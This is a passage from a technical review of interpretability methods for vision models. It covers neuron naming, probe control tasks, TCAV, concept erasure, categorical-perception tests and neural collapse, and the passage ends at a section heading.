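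Later programs test the names they suggest. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose a name and an image generator to make five pictures of it. It runs the pictures through the network, records the unit's average activation and returns this score to the language model, which proposes another name. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a summary, it keeps the name with the highest score. For one neuron, the search began with suggestions such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and arrived at "weightlifting". The starting vocabulary was the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and for a quarter of the neurons the final name was not among them.

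Zaigrajew and colleagues also used an image editor to remove the named object from photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train brought the matching neuron's activation close to zero. The editor sometimes left the object in place or added flaws, so a failed test doesn't necessarily mean the name is wrong.

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to name a unit without example photographs. The researchers give a vision encoder a blank white image, add one sparse-autoencoder direction to its activations, and ask the attached language model what it sees. For one direction, the usual method of describing the photographs that activate it most strongly gave "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". Adding the same direction to the blank image's activations gave a description of thin, intertwined branches with berries.

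Ferrando and colleagues examined 300 directions on which the two methods scored very differently. For over 40% of them, the description from photographs named an animal while the blank-image description named a background. That share fell below 8% when they hid everything outside the active regions. These directions are an extreme sample, but they show how easily a describer can mistake the most noticeable thing in a picture for what the direction represents.

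Blank-image descriptions were less accurate overall. For one encoder, pictures generated from them activated the unit more than a random photograph did about 68% of the time, compared with 72% to 79% for descriptions from photographs. Combining the methods gave 79% to 84%. Free wording can also leave it unclear whether a feature sorts images into categories or measures a quantity. For example, Ferrando and colleagues report a direction described as a "blurred, out-of-focus background creating a sense of depth", which might detect blurred backgrounds, measure blur or measure distance.

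### Names that are too broad or too narrow

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses six images to show how a name that is too general or too specific can get a perfect score. The images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit is active for the dogs and the cat.

| Name | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
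| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The table uses the definitions of precision and recall given above. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two terms because they treat the name as a prediction of the unit's activity. Precision can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and recall can't distinguish "pet" from "dog". Perhaps the most common check is to ask people whether a name fits the images that activate a unit most. This measures only precision, so "animal" would pass.

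To test 18 ways of scoring a name, Oikarinen and colleagues corrupted correct labels. They either removed half of the labels at random, which makes a name too narrow, or doubled their number by adding wrong ones, which makes it too broad. A useful score should fall in both cases. Only five clearly passed, including IoU and the ordinary correlation between labels and activations.

The others failed mostly because units are rarely active. Suppose a unit is active for 100 images out of 10,000, and its name applies to those 100 and 100 more. The name is correct for 99% of the images, but its IoU is only 0.5.

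Tests with generated pictures tend to favour names that are too narrow. Pictures of hens can show that hens activate a unit, but not that ducks do too. This bias affects LINE, which also chooses whichever name produces the highest activation.

### Testing a description on unseen images

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) gives a simple recipe. A model writes one sentence describing a unit, based on up to five strong examples. It then judges whether the sentence fits each example in a new set of strong and random ones. These judgments are scored with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). For the robot's unit above, F1 would be 0.40.

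In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) test a unit's name by using it to predict how active the unit will be. They divide each image into 16 squares and have one model caption every square. A language model reads the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate the unit, then names the unit. It then uses only the name and new captions to predict the activation in every square of five other strongly activating images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

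Across 27 combinations of encoder, autoencoder and image collection, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Shuffling the captions brought it to about zero, so the captions carry useful information. Sixteen people tried a simpler version with two directions. They scored 0.51 on "branches" and 0.63 on "water", while the language model scored 0.66 and 0.88. Low scores may come partly from poor captions rather than from units that are hard to describe. Autoencoders that reconstructed activations almost perfectly still often had low scores, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee nameable units.

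Half of the test images in this procedure activate the feature strongly, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that such a mixture lets overly broad names pass. The test set also includes few images that activate the feature moderately. The snow neuron in ResNet-50 could be mistaken for a pure snow detector, because five random images may not include any of the dogs that activate it weakly.

The results for LINE suggest that this problem is widespread. Pictures of the names it chose activated the units more than comparison images did about 95% of the time. Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured the correlation, across a collection of photographs, between each unit's activation and another model's estimate of how well the name fitted. It averaged only about 0.05, the best result of the four methods they compared. The other model's estimates may be poor, but a name that described a unit's whole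 range of activations should produce a much higher correlation. Scoring the name separately for weak, moderate and strong activations would show at which levels it stops fitting.

### Kinds of feature in vision transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) labelled about 6,600 sparse-autoencoder directions by hand, 200 from each layer studied in three vision transformers (DINOv2, CLIP and one trained on human labels). The researchers based each label on the images and patches that activated the direction most, and cross-checked one another's labels. In a separate blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated directions as easier to interpret than neurons in every layer.

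The team sorted the directions into eleven kinds: line, shape, colour, texture, object, background, position in the image, "semantic" (a shared meaning that may be hard to put into one word), miscellaneous, polysemantic and uninterpretable. Colours and other simple patterns were common in early layers, and objects were common in later ones. This progression was similar in all three networks, so it doesn't depend on training with human labels. One early direction responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the whole corner fell inside a single patch. A direction in layer 5 responded to the foreheads of many different animals. Directions in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some of them responded to the gap between two objects, and others to vanishing points.

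"Object" covered both whole dogs and dogs' noses, so we can't tell from the counts how many directions represent parts. The kinds also don't separate categories from degrees, because the team judged each direction mainly by its strongest examples. For instance, their definition of "line" covers the curve detectors they found in an early layer, which, like those in InceptionV1, are tuned to particular angles.

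## Testing what can be read out with probes

To probe a network, a researcher picks a property, such as whether an image shows a dog, and trains a small extra model, called a probe, to predict it from the network's activations. Naming methods instead start from a unit and look for a property that fits it. The linear readouts that Oquab and colleagues trained on DINOv2 to predict ImageNet classes and distance were probes.

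### How a probe works

If h is the list of activations for an image, the simplest probe for a set of classes is

p = softmax(Wh + b),

where p holds one probability per class, and training sets the weights W and the offsets b. For a quantity such as distance, the probe is a regression, ŷ = w·h + b. The recipe is the same for both:

1. Choose the property and collect images with labels for it.
2. Freeze the network, so that training the probe can't change it.
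3. Run the images through the network and record the activations at one layer.
4. Train the probe on some of the images.
5. Measure its accuracy on images it has not seen.

The researcher also decides which activations the probe receives. A probe on a whole layer tests the layer as a whole, and may succeed by combining hundreds of neurons that each have little to do with dogs. To test a single neuron, the researcher should give the probe only that neuron's activation.

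A successful probe shows that information about the property is available in the activations. The rest of the network may never use that information, and Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, call this perhaps the most important concern about the method. Success also doesn't show that the network sorts anything into categories, because the researcher supplied the classes and the probe drew the boundary between them.

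Even availability means little if the probe is powerful enough, because the pixels already contain all the information the network receives about the dog. Davies and Khakzar give the extreme example of a captioning system with a language model trained on top of a frozen vision encoder. The language model is a probe by the definition above. It learns to write captions, but nobody would conclude from this that the encoder's activations contain English sentences.

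### Checking that the probe did not do the work

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and used that label wherever the word appeared. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

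| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was hardly better than the linear one at the real task but much better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 neurons barely reduced its accuracy and made it far more selective. Training on fewer examples and penalising large weights also helped, but dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

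A control task for images needs something that recurs across images as words recur across sentences, such as kinds of object. Suppose a collection has many photographs of each of 200 kinds of animal and object, and a coin toss labels each kind A or B. In an invented example, one probe scores 92% at telling dogs from everything else and 85% on the random labels. Another scores 88% on dogs and 55% on the random labels, where guessing would give 50%. The first probe is more accurate, but its score is weaker evidence that the activations set dogs apart, because it can learn almost any grouping of the 200 kinds and would probably have learned this one anyway. The second can hardly learn arbitrary groupings, so its 88% must depend much more on how the network arranges its activations.

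Low selectivity is a good reason to distrust a probe, but selectivity is a poor measure of how much information a layer contains. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it appear the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy comes only from the probe. Activations that clearly separate individual words make random labels easier to memorise. Hewitt and Liang saw signs of this in ELMo, whose first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

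Another control is to repeat the experiment on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports this comparison for AlexNet, trained to classify images by shape, texture or colour while the other properties varied independently. Training made the target property easier to read out and the other properties harder, though probes for those still did better than chance. Someone who probed only the shape-trained network might conclude that it had learned to represent colour, when training had removed some of the colour information present in the untrained network.

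### When a probe fails

A probe can score low even when the information is present. Many probes on vision transformers receive the average of all the patch tokens, which can obscure a small object. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tests this by editing each image in two ways, changing only the target or only the background. Whole-image readouts changed little when the target changed and a lot when the background did. The pattern reversed for a readout that first selected the patches relevant to the question. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) also warns that pooling limits what we can conclude from a failed probe.

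Information can also change form between layers. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) examines vision-language models, which attach a language model to a vision encoder to answer questions about images. In two of them, Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, linear probes on the encoder became worse at reading an object's identity and usual colour after the encoder was trained jointly with the language model. Probes on the language model's layers could read both again.

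### A probe for categories and degrees

If a researcher splits dog photographs randomly into training and test images, the same breeds, gardens and even individual dogs will appear in both, and the probe can score well by recognising these. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) avoids a simple version of this problem by always putting the edited and unedited copies of an image in the same set. For the dog probe, the researcher should exclude whole breeds from training in one test, whole kinds of background in another, and whole styles, such as drawings, in a third. The images without dogs need the same variety, or the probe may learn to recognise gardens instead of dogs.

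Holding out combinations of features also helps. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes probes for the position of a point on a chart. Every horizontal and vertical position appeared in training, but some pairings appeared only in the test. Similarly, a probe could be trained on poodles on grass and terriers on sofas, with cat breeds paired with backgrounds in the same way, and tested on the opposite pairings. The researcher should measure selectivity on new photographs of breeds used in training, because a probe cannot predict the random label of a breed that was not in its training data. Results for held-out breeds should be reported separately.

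To test whether a feature is encoded as a category or by degree, which none of the above does, a researcher can compare a class probe with a regression. As a hypothetical example, two noise-free units respond to eight photographs of an obstacle, one at each whole metre from 1 to 8. The graded unit's activation falls steadily with distance, while the category unit's activation is 1 up to 4 metres and 0 beyond.

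| Test | Graded unit | Category unit | Best guess without the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for "nearer than 4.5 metres" | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Accuracy for "nearer than 2.5 metres" | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Average error in distance, all photographs | 0 m | 1 m | 2 m |
| Average error in distance, nearest four only | 0 m | 1 m | 1 m |

A class probe at the first boundary doesn't distinguish the graded unit from the category unit. A moderately successful regression doesn't either, because knowing the category already halves the error. The tests in the second and fourth rows do separate them. The graded unit can be used to classify at any other boundary and to predict distance within a class, whereas the category unit does no better than guessing on either test.

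Real activations are noisy, so the regression needs a control as well. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses one that shuffles the true values among the examples, retrains the probe ten times and reports

error reduction = 1 − (probe's error / average error with shuffled values).

If the probe guesses the average after shuffling, the category unit scores 0.5 over all eight photographs and 0 over the nearest four. When the probes read a whole layer, both may succeed because different units encode the category and the distance.

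### Concept activation vectors

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used the weights of a probe to test whether a classifier's answer is sensitive to a property. They call the probe's direction a concept activation vector. "Concept" here means whatever a set of example images has in common, which is a much weaker notion than a representation that can serve many tasks.

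To test whether stripes matter for zebras, the researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The vector v is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the stripes. For each zebra photograph x, the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇g(f(x)) · v,

where f(x) is the layer's activations and g is the rest of the network, which turns them into the score for "zebra". S(x) is the rate at which that score rises as the activations move along v. The final result, the TCAV score, is the share of zebra photographs with a positive S(x). A score near 1 means that moving towards stripes usually favours "zebra", and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

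For example, the three-activation readout from the first section had weights (1.5, −1, 0.5) for "dog", and the gradient of a linear readout is its weights. If the vector for fur is (0.8, 0, 0.6), the sensitivity is 1.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.5, so a step of 0.1 along the vector raises the score for "dog" by 0.15. The sensitivity here is the same for every image, but in earlier layers it varies, which is why Kim and colleagues count images.

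"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tested TCAV on networks trained with photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers that had captions written on them. Some of the captions were wrong. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions showed how far it relied on the picture. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched this accuracy. For example, as the captions became less reliable, both the score for the picture of a cucumber and the accuracy without captions rose.

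The vector depends heavily on the example images. Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with new random pictures, and discard the result if the average TCAV score isn't reliably different from 0.5. This test eliminated a high score for "dotted" among zebras in one layer. But repetition doesn't help when the examples all share something besides the concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the people in the CEO examples wore suits. A vector learned from dogs that all face the camera would similarly mix dogs with snouts. Räz sees this difficulty in specifying a concept by examples.

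*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding examples stabilises the vector but may not stabilise the TCAV score, because the score counts only whether each sensitivity is above zero. If the true sensitivity is zero, an estimate of 0.001 adds to the score and an estimate of −0.001 doesn't. α-TCAV replaces this count with a smooth function that gives about ½ near zero.

The direction itself may be wrong. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that vectors from a common type of classifier can give arbitrary scores. On artificial birds with known parts, one network's sensitivity to wings came out negative when it should have been positive. To see how this can happen, suppose one activation is stripes plus background noise and a second is the noise alone. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1), although adding stripes changes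 only the first activation. If the zebra score is the first activation plus twice the second, its sensitivity along (1, −1) is −1, but adding stripes raises the score. Subtracting the average activations of the random pictures from those of the striped pictures gives the direction (1, 0) and the right sign.

### Erasing what a probe finds

A tempting way to find out whether a network uses a property is to erase whatever the probe found and see whether performance drops. The usual method takes the probe's direction w, scaled to length 1, and removes that part of the activations:

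h′ = h − (w·h)w.

It then trains a new probe and repeats the step until no linear probe succeeds.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that erasing a probe's direction can also remove features other than the one the probe was trained to detect. Even when one set of activations predicts a property perfectly, a linear probe may also put weight on activations that are only correlated with the property, because that separates the hardest examples by a wider margin. Suppose one activation records dogs and another records snouts, and the dog probe has learned the direction (0.8, 0.6). A dog facing the camera has activations (1, 1), and erasing the probe's direction turns them into (−0.12, 0.16). A later layer that uses only the snout activation has lost 84% of its signal. A researcher would see performance drop and wrongly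 conclude that the layer had been using the dog activation.

Kumar and colleagues confirmed this with text classifiers trained not to use the property in question. One detected contradictions between sentences without relying on negation words such as "nobody". Erasing negation should have made no difference, but when negation and contradiction were correlated in the data, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. In an artificial task, stopping the erasure as soon as accuracy dropped could leave a classifier that relied on the unwanted property more than before. The proof makes simplifying assumptions, but it concerns activations in general, and correlated properties are at least as common in photographs as in text.

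Erasure can also remove too little. Davies and Khakzar describe work on language models in which researchers erased the linear form of a property from one layer, and later layers recovered the property. Stronger methods erase more but risk more damage to everything else. Kumar and colleagues suggest first testing any erasure method on a classifier known not to use the property.

### Readable but unused

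Vision-language models are the clearest recent example of systems that fail to use information probes can read from them. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested these models on six tasks that require looking closely, such as finding the point in one image that corresponds to a marked point in another. The models often performed near chance. Yet when Fu and colleagues probed the visual information at every layer, accuracy was similar to that of the vision encoder alone.

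Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *VLMs Need Words* that the gap between what can be read from a model's activations and what it answers depends on whether things have names. They asked models to match a shape in one picture to one of four in another. For random squiggles, the small model Qwen3VL-2B chose correctly 29.0% of the time, barely better than guessing. Picking the shape whose activations were most similar to the original's was correct 74.2% of the time. For shapes such as stars and circles, the model reached 97.3% when it could reason in words first, and comparing activations reached 100%. The comparison uses no trained probe that could memorise answers, but the reported results are from the best layer, which somewhat inflates its accuracy.

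These models evidently contain detailed information about shape, and they use it much better when there is a word for the category. This reliance on words comes from training. Teaching the models made-up names for the squiggles closed much of the gap, and training them directly on the matching task worked even better, without making the shapes easier to tell apart by name.

In another experiment, a model sometimes failed to use a count that a probe could read from its activations. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used an existing test set, VLMBias, which pairs ordinary pictures with edited versions, such as an ostrich with three legs. One model counted correctly in 138 of the 197 original pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In about half of the answers that gave the usual number instead of the visible one, a probe had favoured the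 true count at an intermediate layer. Swapping in activations from the edited picture changed the output substantially only when the swap was made in late layers.

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how common such failures are in questions about an object's colour, material or shape. Their probe found the needed information in 84.4% of one model's errors and 70.0% of another's. To account for the probe's own mistakes, they also tested it on versions of the images that made the evidence easier or harder to see. If these tests give conservative estimates of the probe's error rates, the true shares are at least 77.5% and 61.0%. Probes can also read an instruction in some robot models that often ignore it.

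Some gaps of this kind are less serious than they look. A model may favour option A whatever the picture shows, and correcting for that bias may be enough to get the right answer. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) therefore compares probes with outputs corrected for bias, and repeats the tests without the image.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles. In the final layers, probes could read the total from a single object's token with over 90% accuracy, but swapping that token for one from an image with a different total didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes read the total poorly from the same tokens, but swapping one could change the answer from 1 to 2. This was one small network on very simple images, but a researcher using probe accuracy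 to find the layers that matter would have picked the wrong ones.

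## Testing whether responses change sharply or gradually

Training a class probe always produces a boundary, even if the network has none of its own. A researcher can test whether the network has one by gradually turning an image of one class into an image of another and measuring how much the network's activations change at each step.

Psychologists developed this kind of test for speech. *Categorical Perception* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2021) describes experiments from 1957 in which American listeners were better at telling a "ba" from a "da" than at telling apart two versions of "ba", even when both pairs differed physically by the same amount. In this pattern, called categorical perception, differences across a category boundary are easier to notice than equal differences within a category.

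Learning a category can produce the effect. Pérez-Gay, Sicotte and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features*, taught people to sort line drawings of fish into two invented kinds. Before and after 200 practice trials, participants rated how different the two fish in a pair looked, on a scale from 1 to 9. About 40% learned to sort the fish. On average, they rated fish of different kinds about 1.5 points further apart than before, and fish of the same kind about 1.2 points closer together. The others had the same amount of practice and feedback, but their ratings changed by less than half a point for different kinds and hardly at all for the same kind. So exposure to the fish can't explain most of the effect.

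Ratings may partly reflect what people know rather than what they see. Someone who has learned that two fish are of different kinds may rate them as more different for that reason alone. Pérez-Gay and colleagues also recorded brain activity and found that a visual response about a tenth of a second after each picture grew only in the learners. This suggests a change in perception, but a later response, which is harder to attribute to perception, better predicted the change in ratings. In an artificial network, researchers can directly measure the distances between internal representations.

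### Measuring the steps

The test has four steps:

1. Make a series of images that changes evenly from a member of one class to a member of another.
2. Run every image through the network and record the activations h at one hidden layer.
3. Measure the distance between each image and the next, usually as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their activations:

d = 1 − (h₁ · h₂) / (‖h₁‖ ‖h₂‖).

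4. Compare the distance at the class boundary with the distances inside each class.

If the layer is graded, all the distances should be similar. If it encodes only the category, they should be close to zero everywhere except at the boundary. Many real layers fall in between, with a peak at the boundary and smaller but clear distances elsewhere. Such a layer exaggerates differences near the boundary but still encodes differences within each class, much as Green suggested for infants' colour vision.

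Averaging the pixels of a dog photo and a cat photo superimposes the two animals instead of producing one halfway between them. Researchers therefore use a second network that compresses images into short codes and turns codes back into images. They move in equal steps from the dog's code to the cat's and generate an image at each step. Equal steps in the code can change the image by unequal amounts, so researchers should also measure how much the pixels change between steps.

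A readout with large weights can turn a gradual change in a hidden unit into a sharp change in the network's final answer, so a sharp change in the answer is not evidence of a boundary in a hidden layer. Suppose a hidden unit's activation a rises from 0 to 1 in ten equal steps as an image of a dog morphs into one of a cat. If the readout's score for "dog" exceeds its score for "cat" by 40 × (0.5 − a), the softmax gives "dog" a probability of 98% at a = 0.4, 50% at 0.5 and 2% at 0.6. The answer flips within two steps, although the hidden unit changes by only 0.1 at each step.

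A peak in the hidden layer also needs controls. The table gives hypothetical results for one dog-to-cat series in three networks with the same architecture.

| Network | Average step inside a class | Step across the boundary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Trained to tell indoor from outdoor photographs | 0.10 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| Trained to tell dogs from cats | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 |

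The untrained network has learned nothing about animals, so its ratio of 1.5 must come from the images or the architecture. Perhaps the ears change shape at that point in the series. The network trained on a different boundary shows whether learning almost anything from photographs would produce the peak. Here that training raises the ratio very little, so most of the ratio of 8 comes from learning to separate dogs from cats. Without these controls, a researcher might report a learned boundary where the images just change faster.

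### Why learning to classify stretches the boundary

*Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) explains why a peak should appear. Suppose images lie on a scale from cat to dog. Well inside either class, a small change in an image's position hardly affects which class is more likely, so the network loses little by ignoring it, but near the boundary the same change can change which class is more likely.

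Their theory compares two kinds of sensitivity, both of them forms of what statisticians call Fisher information. F_cat(x) measures how quickly the probabilities of the classes change with x, and depends only on the data. F_code(x) measures how well a small change in x shows up in the network's slightly noisy activations. Minimising the usual training loss requires the activations to keep as much information about the class as possible. In a wide network, the amount they lose is approximately

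½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] P(x) dx,

where P(x) is how common images at x are. To keep this loss small, F_code has to be large wherever F_cat is large.

Suppose images occur at only two equally common places, one at the boundary with F_cat = 1 and one inside a class with F_cat = 0.07, and the network has 2 units of sensitivity to divide between them. If it gives each place 1 unit, the loss is proportional to 1/1 + 0.07/1 = 1.07. The best division gives 1.58 units to the boundary and 0.42 to the other place, which lowers the figure to 0.80. The best relationship between the network's sensitivity and F_cat depends on what limits the network. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal work out one such limit under which the two are equal.

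Now take two equally common classes whose members follow bell curves along x, with means of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1. Dividing the height of one curve by the height of the other gives e^(2x), so the probability of the class on the right is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)).

This probability changes at the rate p′ = 2p(1 − p). For two classes, F_cat is p′²/p + p′²/(1 − p), which simplifies to p′² / [p(1 − p)], and therefore

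F_cat = 4p(1 − p).

| x | Probability of the right-hand class | Sensitivity, 4p(1 − p) | Square root of the sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (boundary) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 1 (class mean) | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The peak is broad. Sensitivity at the class mean is still 42% of its maximum, so a network that matched it perfectly would keep a good deal of information about differences between ordinary members. The peak is sharper when the classes are better separated. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it is 16 times as high, and sensitivity falls to 7% of that peak at x = 0.5 instead of x = 2. Learning to classify can therefore produce anything from a mildly stretched scale to a nearly all-or-nothing response, depending on how much the classes overlap.

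The last column shows how easily an ideal observer of the activations could tell two nearby images apart, compared with two equally close images at the boundary. At x = 2, this ease has fallen to about a quarter of its boundary value, and the sensitivity to a fourteenth. Cosine distance behaves like the sensitivity because, for small angles, it grows with the square of the angle. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found that the curves for cosine distance and sensitivity had almost the same shape in a network trained on handwritten digits. A plot of cosine distances therefore makes a layer look more categorical than a plot of how easily images can be told apart.

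If one class varies more than the other, the peak shifts from the boundary towards the more variable class. With means of −1 and +1 and standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9, the boundary is at about −0.09 and the peak at about 0.01, a difference that few experiments would detect. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the boundary is at 0.24 and the peak at 0.81, where the more variable class has a probability of 72%. So a peak slightly to one side of the boundary is consistent with the theory if it is on the side of the more variable class.

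The loss formula assumes that the layer has many more neurons than there are relevant properties, that noise is low, and that the network has learned from the full distribution of images rather than a limited sample. Real training never meets the last condition, so the theory needs experimental support.

### What happens from layer to layer

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested it on a series of images that turned a 4 into a 9, two digits that networks often confuse. Before training, the distances between neighbouring images in the hidden layers were fairly even. After training, the distances had a clear peak where the network's answer changed, and the peak was stronger in the second layer. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal also tested a network with three hidden layers, averaging the results over many series between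 different digits. All three layers had a peak, and it grew with depth.

Results with photographs were more varied. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, which it did with about 95% accuracy. The test series formed a loop from a dog to a cat, a second cat, a second dog and back to the first dog. The stretches between the two cats and between the two dogs served as controls, because the image changed there but the class didn't.

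In the last hidden layer, only images on opposite sides of the cat–dog boundary were clearly distinct. In the last convolutional layers, the distance between images peaked at the boundary but also reflected changes from one cat to another. The first convolutional layers had no peak at the boundary, and their largest distance came where a tongue appeared in the animal's mouth, which was also where the pixels changed most. The network would therefore seem graded if only an early layer were tested, and categorical if only the last hidden layer were tested.

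They also measured how much the distances between ordinary photographs of the same class differed from the distances between photographs of different classes. In VGG16, a deep convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the first layers separated the classes hardly better than those of an untrained copy, and the last layers separated them best. This is easier to measure than a series, but it can't show where a response changes or how abruptly, because few real photographs lie between the classes.

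These are all measurements of whole layers, and a layer can have a peak even if no single neuron's response changes abruptly. In their later digit experiments, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal plotted the responses of individual neurons as a 1 turned into a 7. Many changed smoothly, like the curve detectors in InceptionV1, but their slopes were steepest near the boundary. Many moderate slopes in the same part of the series add up to a large distance for the layer. A researcher therefore has to plot the activation of the robot's "dog" unit itself along the series to find out whether it is a category feature.

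### Neural collapse

Training often continues after a network classifies every training image correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse* (2020) that, during this period, the last hidden layer's activations for training images of the same class converge on the class average. The averages also become symmetrically arranged around their common centre. Measured from that centre, the cosine between any two of C class averages approaches −1/(C − 1), which is −1 for two classes and −0.11 for ten. The readout's weights line up with these averages, so the network in effect assigns each image to the class with the nearest average.

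A fully collapsed layer would encode only categories. Every image of a dog in the training set would produce the same activations, whatever the dog's breed, pose or distance from the camera. This is the extreme case of the within-class compression that the theory predicts.

Later studies found limits to this collapse. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran report that it often occurs for training images but not for new ones. They also found that longer training can make the last layer less useful for other tasks. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023), Yang, Steinhardt and Hu tested whether the collapsed points still have internal structure. They merged ten classes of small photographs into five pairs, trained a network on the five new labels, and then grouped its last-layer activations by similarity. The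 groups closely matched the original ten classes, although training had not required the network to separate the two classes in each pair.

Very small distances between activations within a class can still carry information, so a researcher should not treat them as zero without checking. Training a probe to predict distance or breed within the class is a better check than looking at a plot. Collapse also doesn't determine how activations change between classes. The activations for two groups of training images may each have shrunk to a point, but those for a series of in-between images could still move steadily from one point to the other.

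### Networks trained without labels

The theory attributes the peak to training on classes, so a network trained without labels has no obvious reason to stretch the boundary between dogs and cats, though it may still separate them. Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model*. Their small network first learned, without labels, to restore damaged inputs, and then learned to sort the inputs into two classes. Each input was a list of up to 100 features with values of −1 or 1. Some features always differed between the classes, and the rest were random.

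When a large share of the features differed between the classes, adding labels hardly changed the distances in the hidden layer. When the share was smaller, labels moved the classes apart and drew the members of each class together. Thériault and colleagues explain that a network that learns to reconstruct its inputs mainly encodes whatever varies most. If many features change with the class, the difference between classes is one of the largest sources of variation, so the network encodes it without labels. At the smallest shares, the separation added by labels shrank again, because the network had discarded so many irrelevant features that all its distances became shorter. The ratio of between-class to within-class distances is therefore more informative than the distances themselves.

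If the same holds for vision encoders, DINOv2 should separate dogs from teacups without labels, since they differ in shape, texture, colour and surroundings, but it should have more trouble with classes that differ in only a few details. That may be why Liu and colleagues' DINO model was much worse than CLIP at telling car models apart, although the two were about equal on ImageNet. Good separation of very different classes is therefore weak evidence that a network trained without labels has learned a boundary between them.

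A network like DINOv2 may have boundaries elsewhere even if it shows no peak between dogs and cats. DINOv2 learns to sort image crops into many unnamed bins, and its responses may change more sharply at the borders between those bins. These borders could separate close-ups from distant views, or blurred backgrounds from sharp ones. A researcher who tests only boundaries between categories with English names would miss them.

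DINOv2's representation of a patch's position in the image becomes more clearly graded with depth. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to identify each patch's position. In the early layers, the probes identified the exact position almost perfectly, and their directions for different positions spread across many dimensions. By the final layers, these directions had shrunk to a two-dimensional plane, and the probes could no longer identify the exact position. Fel and colleagues compare this to a change from separate codes for places to continuous horizontal and vertical coordinates. The digit networks changed in the opposite direction, but their training rewarded them for separating classes, while nothing in DINOv2's training divides the image into labeled zones.

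### Boundaries that come from the input's format

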